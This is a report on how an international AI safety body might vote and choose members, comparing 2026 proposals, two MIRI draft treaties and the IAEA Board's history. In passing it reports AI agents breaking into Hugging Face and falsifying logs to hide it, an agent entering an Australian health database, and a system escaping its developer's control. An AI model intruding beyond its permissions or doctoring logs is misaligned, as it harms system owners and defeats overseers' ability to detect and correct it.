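# Decision rules and membership design for international AI safety bodies

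## What an international AI safety body would have to decide

An international AI safety body is an organisation of states that sets limits on advanced AI, checks that its members keep them, or both. None exists yet. In the autumn of 2026, more than twenty governments and the UN Secretary-General asked states to start work on something like one. They are mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build, mostly in the United States and China. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made this comparison, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

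Even a treaty with many prohibitions can create a body that is unable to act if the voting rule lets the wrong state block a decision. It therefore matters who the members are, how many of them must agree, and on which decisions.

### Organs and voting terms

Bodies of this kind usually have a plenary, an executive and a secretariat. Every member state sits in the plenary, which typically meets once a year to pass the budget and fill seats. The IAEA's plenary is its General Conference, and many environmental treaties have a conference of the parties. The executive, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors, is smaller and makes decisions between plenary sessions. The secretariat is the permanent staff under a director-general. It inspects, reports and makes proposals, but does not vote. An inspector can report that a site's records do not add up, but normally only the representatives of other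 states can declare that a government has broken its obligations.

The voting terms are easy to mix up. Suppose a 15-member executive has to decide whether to send inspectors to a data centre.

Unanimity means that every member must vote in favour. Fourteen votes for the inspection and one abstention are not enough.

Under consensus, members don't vote. The chair asks whether any member formally objects, and if none does, the inspection goes ahead, even if three members dislike it but stay silent. The UN General Assembly used this procedure in August 2025 to adopt its resolution on AI governance, which set out how two new UN bodies would be established and run (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

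A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half. If the treaty requires two thirds of all members to approve an inspection, a body with 15 members needs 10 votes.

A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal defeats a decision. With *n* members and *q* votes needed, its size is *n* − *q* + 1. Here it is six, because six refusals leave at most nine of the ten votes needed. Some treaties count only the members that are present and vote yes or no, which can change this number. If three of the 15 members abstain under that rule, the inspection needs eight of the remaining 12 votes, and five members can stop it.

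A veto is the power of one member to block a decision that enough others support. If members vote 14 to one for an inspection and the one opponent holds a veto, the inspection does not happen. On the UN Security Council, five named permanent members have this power. Unanimity and consensus rules give it to every member, including the state to be inspected, unless the treaty excludes that state from decisions about its own case.

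### Six kinds of decision

Some decisions would be less contentious than that inspection. The body's decisions fall into roughly six kinds, which differ considerably in urgency and in who bears the burden.

The slowest decisions are about admitting members and filling seats. Negotiators would spend years settling most of this in the treaty, and elections would then follow a fixed schedule. A month's delay harms nobody. States left off the executive lose influence. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained in November 2026 that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Sitting members also lose a little influence when seats are added, because each existing vote counts for less.

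Decisions about technical limits cannot wait as long. A limit might be a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, or a list of capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, that call for extra tests. Somebody has to revise these limits as the technology changes, probably within months. A UN scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to a UN timeline (2026). Who loses depends on the form of the limit. A ceiling on capability hurts the developers closest to it and the states that host them. An expensive testing requirement may hurt the leaders less than the firms trying to catch up, so the same state could vote for one limit and against the other.

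Routine inspections can follow a schedule that members have accepted in advance. The hard case is an inspection that the host does not want, which the body would have to approve within days because digital evidence is easy to alter. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government with weeks of warning could deliberately do the same. The host risks exposing trade secrets and perhaps military ones, and it suffers some embarrassment even if the inspectors find nothing.

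In an emergency, such as a system escaping its developer's control or proving far more capable than its tests suggested, the body may have only hours to act. Gathering several dozen ambassadors and letting them consult their capitals could easily take longer than the emergency lasts. An order to shut the system down would harm the state that hosts it and every customer of the company concerned, but delay could harm people in other countries. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australia had no authority over OpenAI.

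Finding a state in breach should go more slowly, over weeks or months. A non-compliance finding is a formal decision by the executive or the plenary that a state has broken its obligations. Because a false finding would damage the body as well as the state, the secretariat needs time to get it right, and the accused state needs time to respond. The accused state loses the most from a finding, but its allies on the executive are also in an awkward position, since they must either vote against it or defend it in public.

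Finally, the body would have to decide what happens after it finds that a state has broken the rules. The penalty could be suspending the state's vote, cutting off technical help or chip exports, or reporting the matter to the Security Council. Penalties can follow weeks after a finding, but one that comes three years later will deter few people. They also hurt the states that carry them out, since a country that stops selling chips to an offender loses the sales. The body would also have to decide who compensates the injured. Mottley said an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, but no international body is currently responsible for making it pay.

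One voting rule is unlikely to suit all six decisions. Consensus may be tolerable for admitting a new member, where the worst result is a long wait. But if the executive needs consensus to find a breach, an accused member that sits on it can block the finding.

### What exists in late 2026

As of late November 2026, none of the international arrangements below can require a state to limit its AI development or admit inspectors.

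The closest proposal to a safety body is the Call for Control, which Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September. Its initial signatories were 22 leaders representing 20 states and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

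The request covers about half of the six kinds of decision. Standards are technical limits, or could become limits. Verification implies inspections, although "enable" leaves open whether the institution would carry them out itself. Convening states is a response to an emergency, but somebody must first decide that a system has crossed a threshold, and the states would still have to decide what to do when they met. The request doesn't mention findings of breach or consequences. The Call also has no legal force. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at launch. The number of states had grown to 32 by the eve of a UN summit in Barbados in November, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Head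 Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

At that summit, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). In his closing remarks to reporters, he asked member states only to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Gill had already said that the framework would be a structure within which countries build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. It is hard to see how the oversight would work on those terms, since an overseer needs an obligation to check against. Guterres went a little further in the Security Council the next day, where he spoke of common baselines for frontier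 systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading states.

The UN already has two standing arrangements on AI, which the General Assembly set up by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*. They therefore take no instructions from governments and cannot commit governments to anything. They can establish facts that states would otherwise argue about, and in September they published an account of the Hugging Face break-in. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum where governments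 talk. According to GDN Online, it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to discuss how to set rules, with no treaty planned. The second meeting will be in New York in 2027.

Outside the UN, France brought governments and companies together in support of a Paris Call on 9 November. The first signatories were six states and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two weeks later, the French president counted 18 heads of state and government. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

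After a summit in late September, the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, announced their own dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the Americans now use the term "super intelligence". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Even the warning channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident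 must be before one tells the other. Neither state can outvote the other in such a dialogue, so both would have to accept the threshold.

### The states that must join and the states to constrain

The United States opposes anything stronger. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that his country would accept no "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He supported international dialogue but argued that each country's own representatives should make its rules. He objects to outsiders making a country's decisions, which most of the six kinds of decision above would involve. He had rejected global governance of AI in nearly the same words earlier in the year, as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports.

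China's position is less clear. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But President Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The same article reports that Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI under human control. Accepting oversight in principle commits a country to little as long as nobody has drafted the inspection clause. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to Guterres's framework.

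Producing states are those that host frontier AI developers, large computing capacity or a hard-to-replace part of the AI chip supply chain, though which of these criteria should count is disputed. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a body without the main producing states could set strict limits and inspect its members' data centres without reaching any of the models people worry about.

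Those same states are also the most likely subjects of a serious finding, because a state with no frontier developer and little computing power can hardly break a limit on frontier training. A body with a broad remit would find faults in many more countries, since, as Gill says in an interview with Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, AI can do harm wherever people deploy it without safeguards. The IAEA is a less reassuring precedent than it sounds, because the states it has found in non-compliance had promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers face much lighter checks. An AI body would have to inspect its strongest members first. Those members could use any power to block decisions to protect themselves, but without that power they would have a good reason never to sign the treaty.

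## The executives proposed in draft AI agreements

Few researchers have drafted treaty text for an AI safety body. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), itself an early draft, noted that there were few concrete proposals. The two most detailed drafts since then are both linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In November, MIRI's technical governance team published a reworked version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

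Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), a limit that some 2025 models had already exceeded. Neither draft has any official standing. The group that wrote the first admits that its members are not policymakers and don't know international law well, and both groups call their numbers guesses. The drafts use most of the same mechanisms, but their executives have little in common.

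### Fifteen members and a majority vote

The first draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. *Article III* gives the agency a plenary called the Conference of the Parties, a 15-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Five of the Council's seats are permanent and go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. The Conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, five each year. The draft provides for "equitable geographic representation" and leaves the details to an annex.

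Each Council member has one vote, and no member has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires a two-thirds majority, and Article III sets a simple majority for everything else. The quorum, the number of members who must be present for a decision to count, is two thirds of the Council, or ten members.

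On these terms the Council could inspect anyone. If the United States opposed an inspection of one of its data centres, it would have one vote out of 15. Eight of the ten elected members could approve the inspection even if all five permanent members voted against it.

The draft is less clear about what counts as a majority. If it means a majority of all members, a decision needs eight votes. If it means a majority of those present, six votes, or 40% of the Council, are enough when only ten members attend. Article X, on inspections, requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which seems to mean eight votes. The article on disputes sets no threshold for deciding that a state has violated the treaty, so the general rule applies, and that rule uses only the word "majority". Read literally, the draft might require eight votes to approve an inspection but only six to find a state in violation.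 The drafters probably didn't intend this, and adding "of all members" would fix it.

The quorum rule makes it easier for the five permanent members to block an inspection by walking out than by withholding their votes. With everyone present, they need three allies, because eight refusals leave only seven votes in favour. If they walk out, they need only one ally, because six absences leave nine members, too few for the Council to decide anything. Although the draft gives the permanent members no veto, they can fairly easily stop a meeting if they agree among themselves. A lower quorum would make this harder, but it would also let fewer members carry a vote.

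Another clause requires the Council to decide "matters of substance" by consensus as far as possible. If the members don't reach consensus within 24 hours, they decide by a majority of those present and voting. It is unclear whether the clause applies to more than technical changes. Its opening seems to cover every important decision, but it sits among the rules on technical changes that the Secretariat proposes, and it ends by providing for the Council to accept or reject "the changes". If it does cover inspections, a host could gain two days, which is a long time when the evidence is digital. The first day would pass while the Director-General sought consensus, and the second because Article X gives the host 24 hours to grant access.

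Articles III and IV are also inconsistent. Article III lists only the Director-General's appointment and recall as needing more than a majority, but Article IV requires two thirds of the Council to exempt activities such as medical AI from the training limits. A lawyer would probably treat the specific clause in Article IV as an exception to the general one in Article III.

Even a unanimous Council might be unable to send inspectors, because the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the members of the team. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if states had to accept the names in advance. But the draft has no rule for an inspected state that rejects every name, and the second draft repeats the clause almost unchanged.

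### Two members and consensus

Scher and colleagues drop the Conference of the Parties and replace the Council of 15 with one that initially consists of the United States and China. This Council approves challenge inspections, appoints the Director-General, adopts the budget and oversees the Coalition Technical Body, which does the work of a secretariat. Other states can attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they have no vote. The Council's members alone fund the regular budget.

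The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Council but doesn't define "proactive". It no longer includes the 24-hour clause with its fallback vote, so the Council can't make these decisions if its members disagree. Each member can also veto decisions of the Technical Body.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the rule as "unanimous consensus", which conflates two rules. Silence counts as agreement under consensus but not under unanimity, so the difference could matter if one founder boycotted a meeting. The draft sets no quorum, so it is unclear whether an absent founder would count as agreeing. It also has no procedure for a deadlock over the Director-General. Either founder could leave the post vacant by refusing every candidate, or keep a sympathetic incumbent in office by refusing a recall.

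The rules for approving training runs changed just as much. Under both drafts, a state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. In the first draft, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. In the second, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. This applies in every member state, so a Brazilian university training a large translation model would normally need both inspectors' signatures, and Brazil would have no vote on the body that supervises the inspectors.

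The amendment rules follow the same pattern. Under the first draft, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. Amendments that the Council recommends instead pass unless a party rejects them within 90 days. Either way, even the smallest member could block a change to the voting rules. Under the second draft, the two founders can amend the agreement by themselves, and their changes take effect for every party.

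| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the executive | 5 permanent, 10 elected | United States and China at first |
| Plenary | Yes, one vote per state | No, only review conferences |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Veto | None | Each Council member, also over the Technical Body |
| Quorum | 10 of 15 | No rule |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
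| Choice of inspectors | Inspected and requesting states must both approve | Same |
| Finding of breach | No separate rule; majority by default | No separate rule; probably consensus |
| Director-General | Two thirds | Consensus |
| Amendments | No party may object | Consensus of the Council |

### Inspecting a founder

The Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus. If American intelligence spotted what looked like an undeclared data centre in western China and Washington asked for an inspection, China could block it by objecting. The United States could block an inspection of its own sites in the same way. The other members have no vote and can be inspected if both founders, the United States and China, agree.

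Scher and colleagues rely on parallel national verification instead of enforceable inspection. They expect that neither power would trust anyone else's conclusions, so Article X has each run its own checks with its own intelligence services. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered. Under the first draft, the agency would instead keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

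How much assurance this gives depends on what is hidden and where. Satellites can pick up much of the construction, cooling and electricity use that a large data centre requires. It is far harder to tell from outside what the chips are computing, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to them. They also concede that foreign intelligence may not reach projects inside military facilities, and they hope whistleblowers will fill some of the gap. But a secret military project is the sort of site that a founder would refuse to open. The draft makes challenge inspections optional for the two states with the most capacity to cheat, even though Scher and colleagues call these inspections a critical function, because without a credible threat of detection each side may fear that the other is cheating.

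A founder that refused an inspection could still face consequences. The other founder would see the refusal, might suspect a violation, and could withhold approval from the refusing state's declared training runs. As a last resort, it could use the sanctions, or even the force, that the draft permits. Two governments that both want the agreement to survive might therefore let inspectors in even though neither has to. It is reasonable to hope for this in the early years, but it becomes less likely as one side comes to care less about the agreement, which is when inspections would matter most.

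The veto over the Technical Body extends beyond inspections. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities in a model during training, the Technical Body can order a pause. On a plain reading, the United States could veto a pause of an American run. China's inspector could have stopped the same run from starting, before anyone knew how the model would turn out, but nothing in the draft lets the inspector withdraw approval partway through.

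Consensus works rather better for the limits themselves. The ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP stands until both founders agree to raise the threshold, and Scher and colleagues count this resistance to short-term pressure as a strength. A deadlock between the founders leaves the limits in place, but it also keeps inspectors out. Under the first draft, a majority of the Council could loosen the same limit once the Secretariat had proposed the change.

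But an unchanged limit can still become weaker. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold each year. Their agreement restricts the research behind that trend, but if the restrictions failed and the trend continued for two years, a training run just under the limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation two years earlier. The Director-General could tighten the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both founders approved it.

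### The comparison with the IAEA's Board

Scher and colleagues write that their Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has no board. The Board of Governors belongs to the IAEA, a separate organisation that dates from 1957, more than a decade before the treaty. This is stated correctly in a footnote to the first draft.

The slip is minor, but the comparison with the IAEA's Board is also weak. Both bodies supervise a technical staff and help choose its head, but the Board has 35 members and can adopt a resolution over any one member's objection. The first draft's Council of 15 was much more like the Board, and changing it to two members who decide by consensus removed most of the resemblance.

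The same passage of the second draft cites better precedents, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the strategic arms reduction treaties. Under those agreements, Washington and Moscow checked each other's compliance, and no third party could outvote either of them. The INF Treaty lasted more than 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. No outside body had the authority to settle the accusation. That episode is a better guide than the IAEA to how a US–China council would handle a serious dispute.

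### Two states or many

The case for starting with only the United States and China is that competitors elsewhere would need longer to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two governments would therefore get most of the early delay without having to negotiate with other states. Scher and colleagues add that rules are easier to revise when few states can block changes, and AI rules would need revising often.

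They expect nearly every other country to follow because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions on those that hold out. Recent events partly fit this sequence. On MIRI's suggested path to the agreement, the two governments set up secure channels between senior officials early on, with verified limits coming much later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 looks like a modest start on those channels.

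The Council may never grow, though. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues anticipated that other states with power or leverage over AI development might join it. In MIRI's May 2026 summary, the Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two founders. Neither text sets a test for admitting a third member, and either founder could block one. They would have reasons to, because under consensus each new member brings another veto. In a Council of ten, any of the ten governments could stop an inspection. Enlarging the Council while keeping it able to act would therefore also require changing the voting rule, which both founders would have to agree to.

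Leaving other states out is also awkward because the two founders don't control the whole supply chain. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that TSMC makes them, and that TSMC depends on machines built only by ASML. TSMC is in Taiwan, for which Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement. ASML is Dutch. Under their agreement, the Technical Body would have to approve sales of these machines, and the United States or China could veto the approval. The Netherlands would give up control over its most important technology company without getting a vote. It might agree under enough pressure, but pressure is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last for decades.

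Secretary-General Guterres made a broader version of this objection at the launch of a new AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries could not govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A plenary would meet part of this objection fairly easily, because a small state with a seat there could question the founders in public and vote on the budget without slowing down an urgent inspection. The second draft dropped the plenary along with the larger Council, although the case for a small executive was no reason to drop the plenary.

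But a broad membership does not bring in the producing states. The UN General Assembly approved its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against, according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Guterres was helping to launch, has a similar gap. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Russia, Brazil and South Africa among them, but not the United States, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records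 that at least five more states signed on 31 July, among them Iran and Vietnam.

WAICO is also hard to compare with the two drafts because Xinhua's account of its launch describes no executive, voting rule or power to inspect. The account covers WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai and its aims, which are mostly about development and making AI safe and fair.

*Harnessing AI*, a proposal for a treaty-making initiative, tries to avoid choosing between a broad body and a powerful one. Any state could join at any time, but if the United States or China joined first, its participation would be suspended until the other joined, so neither would have to accept limits while its main rival stayed free of them. States that joined early would get temporary voting advantages, which gives smaller states a reason not to wait. The risk is that these smaller states would spend years building a body with almost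 nothing to inspect, and the two superpowers would then want to renegotiate the rules before taking part.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee development above a computing threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes are specialist bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Specialists might judge a dangerous training run faster and better than ambassadors would. But most of the institutes answer to national governments, so disputes between states could easily carry over to them.

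The two-state council protects the United States and China more than any of the other designs, but even it might not overcome Kratsios's objection to outsiders making a country's decisions. Under the November 2025 draft, the United States could block any inspection of its own sites, but a Chinese inspector would still be present in American training facilities and could refuse to let a large training run begin.

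## How the IAEA Board of Governors is composed and votes

No state has a permanent seat or a veto on the IAEA's Board of Governors, yet most of the leading nuclear states have sat on it almost continuously since 1957. The rules behind this are in Article VI of the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, which MCIS CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010) reprints.

### Thirty-five seats

The outgoing Board chooses some members of the next Board. At least 60 days before each annual General Conference, it designates the ten member states it considers "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which under the Statute includes the production of source materials, chiefly natural uranium. It also designates the most advanced member state in each of these eight areas that has none of the ten: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South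 East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. Three areas have none of the ten, so there are 13 designated seats.

The Statute doesn't fix the number of designated members. If the ten came from four areas instead of five, there would be 14, and the Board would have 36 members. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again every year.

The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Twenty of these seats are reserved for particular areas: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for South East Asia and the Pacific and for the Far East. North America has none because the drafters expected both the United States and Canada to hold designated seats. The last two seats can go to states from any of several areas. In practice, the states in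 each area usually agree among themselves whose turn it is.

A state that has held one of the 20 area seats must sit out the next term. In 1977 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, complained that this rule treated elected members worse than designated ones (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, based on the agency's archives).

### What "most advanced" means

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced". Experts drew up scoring schemes in 1977 and 1989, and the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) reproduces the later one. Assessors give each state a mark of up to seven in each of seven subjects, then multiply each mark by a weight. Nuclear power and the reactor industry count as one subject, with a weight of 7. The fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, also has a weight of 7. Safety and research have 5 each. International collaboration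 and other applications, such as medicine, have 3 each, and uranium production has 1. The maximum total is 217 points. Uranium production can earn at most seven of these, although it is the only activity that Article VI names.

Assessors are supposed to treat states with similar totals as equal. This is sensible, but it prevents the scheme from settling a close contest for the last seat, when the Board would most need it.

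Belgium circulated the scheme again in 1995, during talks on reforming the Board. The Philippines proposed 13 criteria of its own and added that only states in the NPT or a comparable non-proliferation regime should sit on the Board, which would probably have excluded India. The participants did not agree on either list. They decided to keep designating members in alphabetical order, which means the Board does not have to rank them.

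Two years later, an expert group had a list of seven criteria with dozens of indicators, from the number of power reactors to the types of radioisotopes a country uses. IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) records fair support for the list but no agreement on weights. The experts were also divided over whether payments to the agency and non-proliferation commitments should count. The Board's chair suggested using the list as a guideline without weights. With so many indicators and no weights, members could almost always have justified choosing either of two serious candidates.

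A majority of the outgoing Board decides which states count as "most advanced". In June 1977 the chair nominated Egypt for the African seat that South Africa had held since 1957, and the Board upheld the choice by 19 votes to 13, with one abstention. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* points out that Egypt had a very modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium. The Board actually replaced South Africa because of apartheid. Developing countries were able to win the vote because an enlargement in 1973 had given them a slim majority on the Board. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, after its transition to democracy and with Egypt's agreement.

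The Board could therefore twice change who held a seat without amending the Statute, but the technical criterion didn't protect a state that met it better than its replacement did. The same could in principle happen to the United States or China, so a designated seat is less secure than a permanent one.

Changes of this kind have been rare. Brazil held the designated Latin American seat in 1957, Argentina had taken it by 1963, and Brazil had it again in 1973. In both 1963 and 1973, the state without the designated seat sat on the Board as an elected member. Italy gave up nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and several European states that had contested its designated seat stopped building reactors or decided to phase them out. Fischer observed in 1997 that these states showed little embarrassment about being candidates for designation as leading nuclear states. In 2015 Iran complained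 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The complaint had some basis, because the designated members vote on the next year's designations.

### The producers' seats

The American draft of 1955 gave uranium much more weight. It proposed a Board with 16 seats: five for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other principal producers and contributors, and six for elected members. Fischer, who took part in the negotiations, explains that the drafters had to name the eight states that would share the five producer seats, partly because some production figures were still secret.

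Belgium, then one of the main uranium producers, argued that there would be no agency without the producers and that they should be on the Board "as a right accruing to them as producers". Burma warned of a monopoly by a few countries. India's delegate said that domination of the Board by a few industrial states would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Egypt wanted states that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it.

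India also proposed the compromise. A group of 12 states revised the draft in Washington in 1956 and adopted India's formula, which gave Board seats to the five most advanced states in the world and to the most advanced state in each area that had none of the five. By Fischer's account, nine of the 12, including India, could expect to stay on the Board indefinitely, and the other three could expect to serve every other year.

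The first Board, in 1957, had 23 members. The Statute reserved two seats for producers it named. Belgium was to alternate with Portugal in one, and Czechoslovakia with Poland in the other. A third seat was for a supplier of technical assistance, at first Sweden. The Philippines had proposed filling all three seats by election but didn't press for a vote.

The producer seats lasted 16 years. A list of states in a treaty soon goes out of date, as the Statute's list of producers did. Belgium's uranium had come mainly from the Congo, which became independent in 1960, but the Statute still named Belgium more than a decade later. By 1969 Belgium itself was arguing that nuclear power capacity and fuel-cycle capability should decide who was designated. Mexico proposed abolishing the producer seats, and in 1970 the General Conference approved an amendment that abolished them and raised the number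 of globally most advanced members from five to nine. After the amendment took effect in 1973, Czechoslovakia was the only one of the four named producers left on the Board, and it had to win an elected seat.

Newer uranium producers didn't benefit from any of this. In 1977 Niger called it absurd that Africa and the Middle East and South Asia, which included the principal uranium producers, might be unable to make themselves heard on the Board. In the same debate, the United States wanted financial support for the agency to count.

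States generally favoured the criteria that suited them, and a 1988 working group made little progress in overcoming this. The group tried six ways of dividing the seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and payments to the agency. It concluded that no single factor would produce an ideal Board.

### Adding seats

An amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all member states. The General Conference has approved four amendments on the Board's composition.

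| Approved | In force | Seats | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1963 | 23 to 25 | Two more elected seats, to improve the representation of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America |
| 1970 | 1973 | 25 to 34 | Producer seats abolished, nine globally most advanced members, 22 elected |
| 1984 | 1989 | 34 to 35 | Ten globally most advanced members, to make room for China |
| 1999 | Not yet | 35 to 43 | 18 designated and 25 elected members |

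The Board recommended the 1984 amendment unanimously and without discussion, as the People's Republic of China was joining the agency. No sitting member had to give up a seat. China joined the Board the same year, although the amendment came into force only in 1989, according to the IAEA, or in 1990, according to Mayhew. The existing formula allowed this because, if China took one of the nine global places from a state that was alone in its area, that state could return as the area's most advanced member, and the number of designated seats would rise from 12 to 13.

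By then, members had been arguing about the elected seats for seven years. In 1977 five states had asked for three more seats for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the seats on the Board. Britain doubted that a larger Board would be efficient, and some members feared that the other areas would all ask for more seats too. The sponsors cut their request to one more seat for each of the two areas, but it still failed.

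Spain proposed a more ambitious solution in 1982. The number of seats would be the agency's total membership divided by an agreed factor, so the Board would grow automatically as states joined. Designated seats would go to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, which the agency could verify. This might have prevented decades of argument, but developing countries wanted their extra seats first, and the Soviet Union considered a later version too radical.

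In 1999, the General Conference approved an amendment to expand the Board from 35 to 43 seats. By 2025, 68 states had accepted it, but 120 acceptances were required, up from 96 in 2007, because new states kept joining the agency. Eight states accepted between 2017 and 2025, about one a year. At that pace, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about half a century, even if the agency admitted no more members. The Board has become much less representative, with seats for 23 of 60 members in 1957 and 35 of roughly 180 now.

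The Board has done better with changes it can make on its own authority, without a treaty amendment. When elections again produced no African member in 1961, it offered two African states non-voting places, which Ghana and Tunisia took up the next year. Some members called this second-class membership. In 1988 the Board opened its committees on budgets and technical assistance to states outside the Board, again without giving them a vote.

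### States without an area

Even with 120 acceptances, the 1999 amendment cannot enter into force until the Board adopts a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas and the General Conference confirms it. Each decision requires 90% of those present and voting, so if 180 states voted in the Conference, 19 could block the list.

The main obstacle was Israel. In 1997 the chair proposed placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia and suggested that it promise not to seek a seat for four years. In 1998 the Arab states said they could accept any solution that kept Israel out of that area until there was a comprehensive peace. The 90% rule and a rule that later changes need consensus in every affected area largely gave them this protection. The Board still hasn't adopted a list. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some said the subject was too sensitive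 to touch, and others said there were several drafts.

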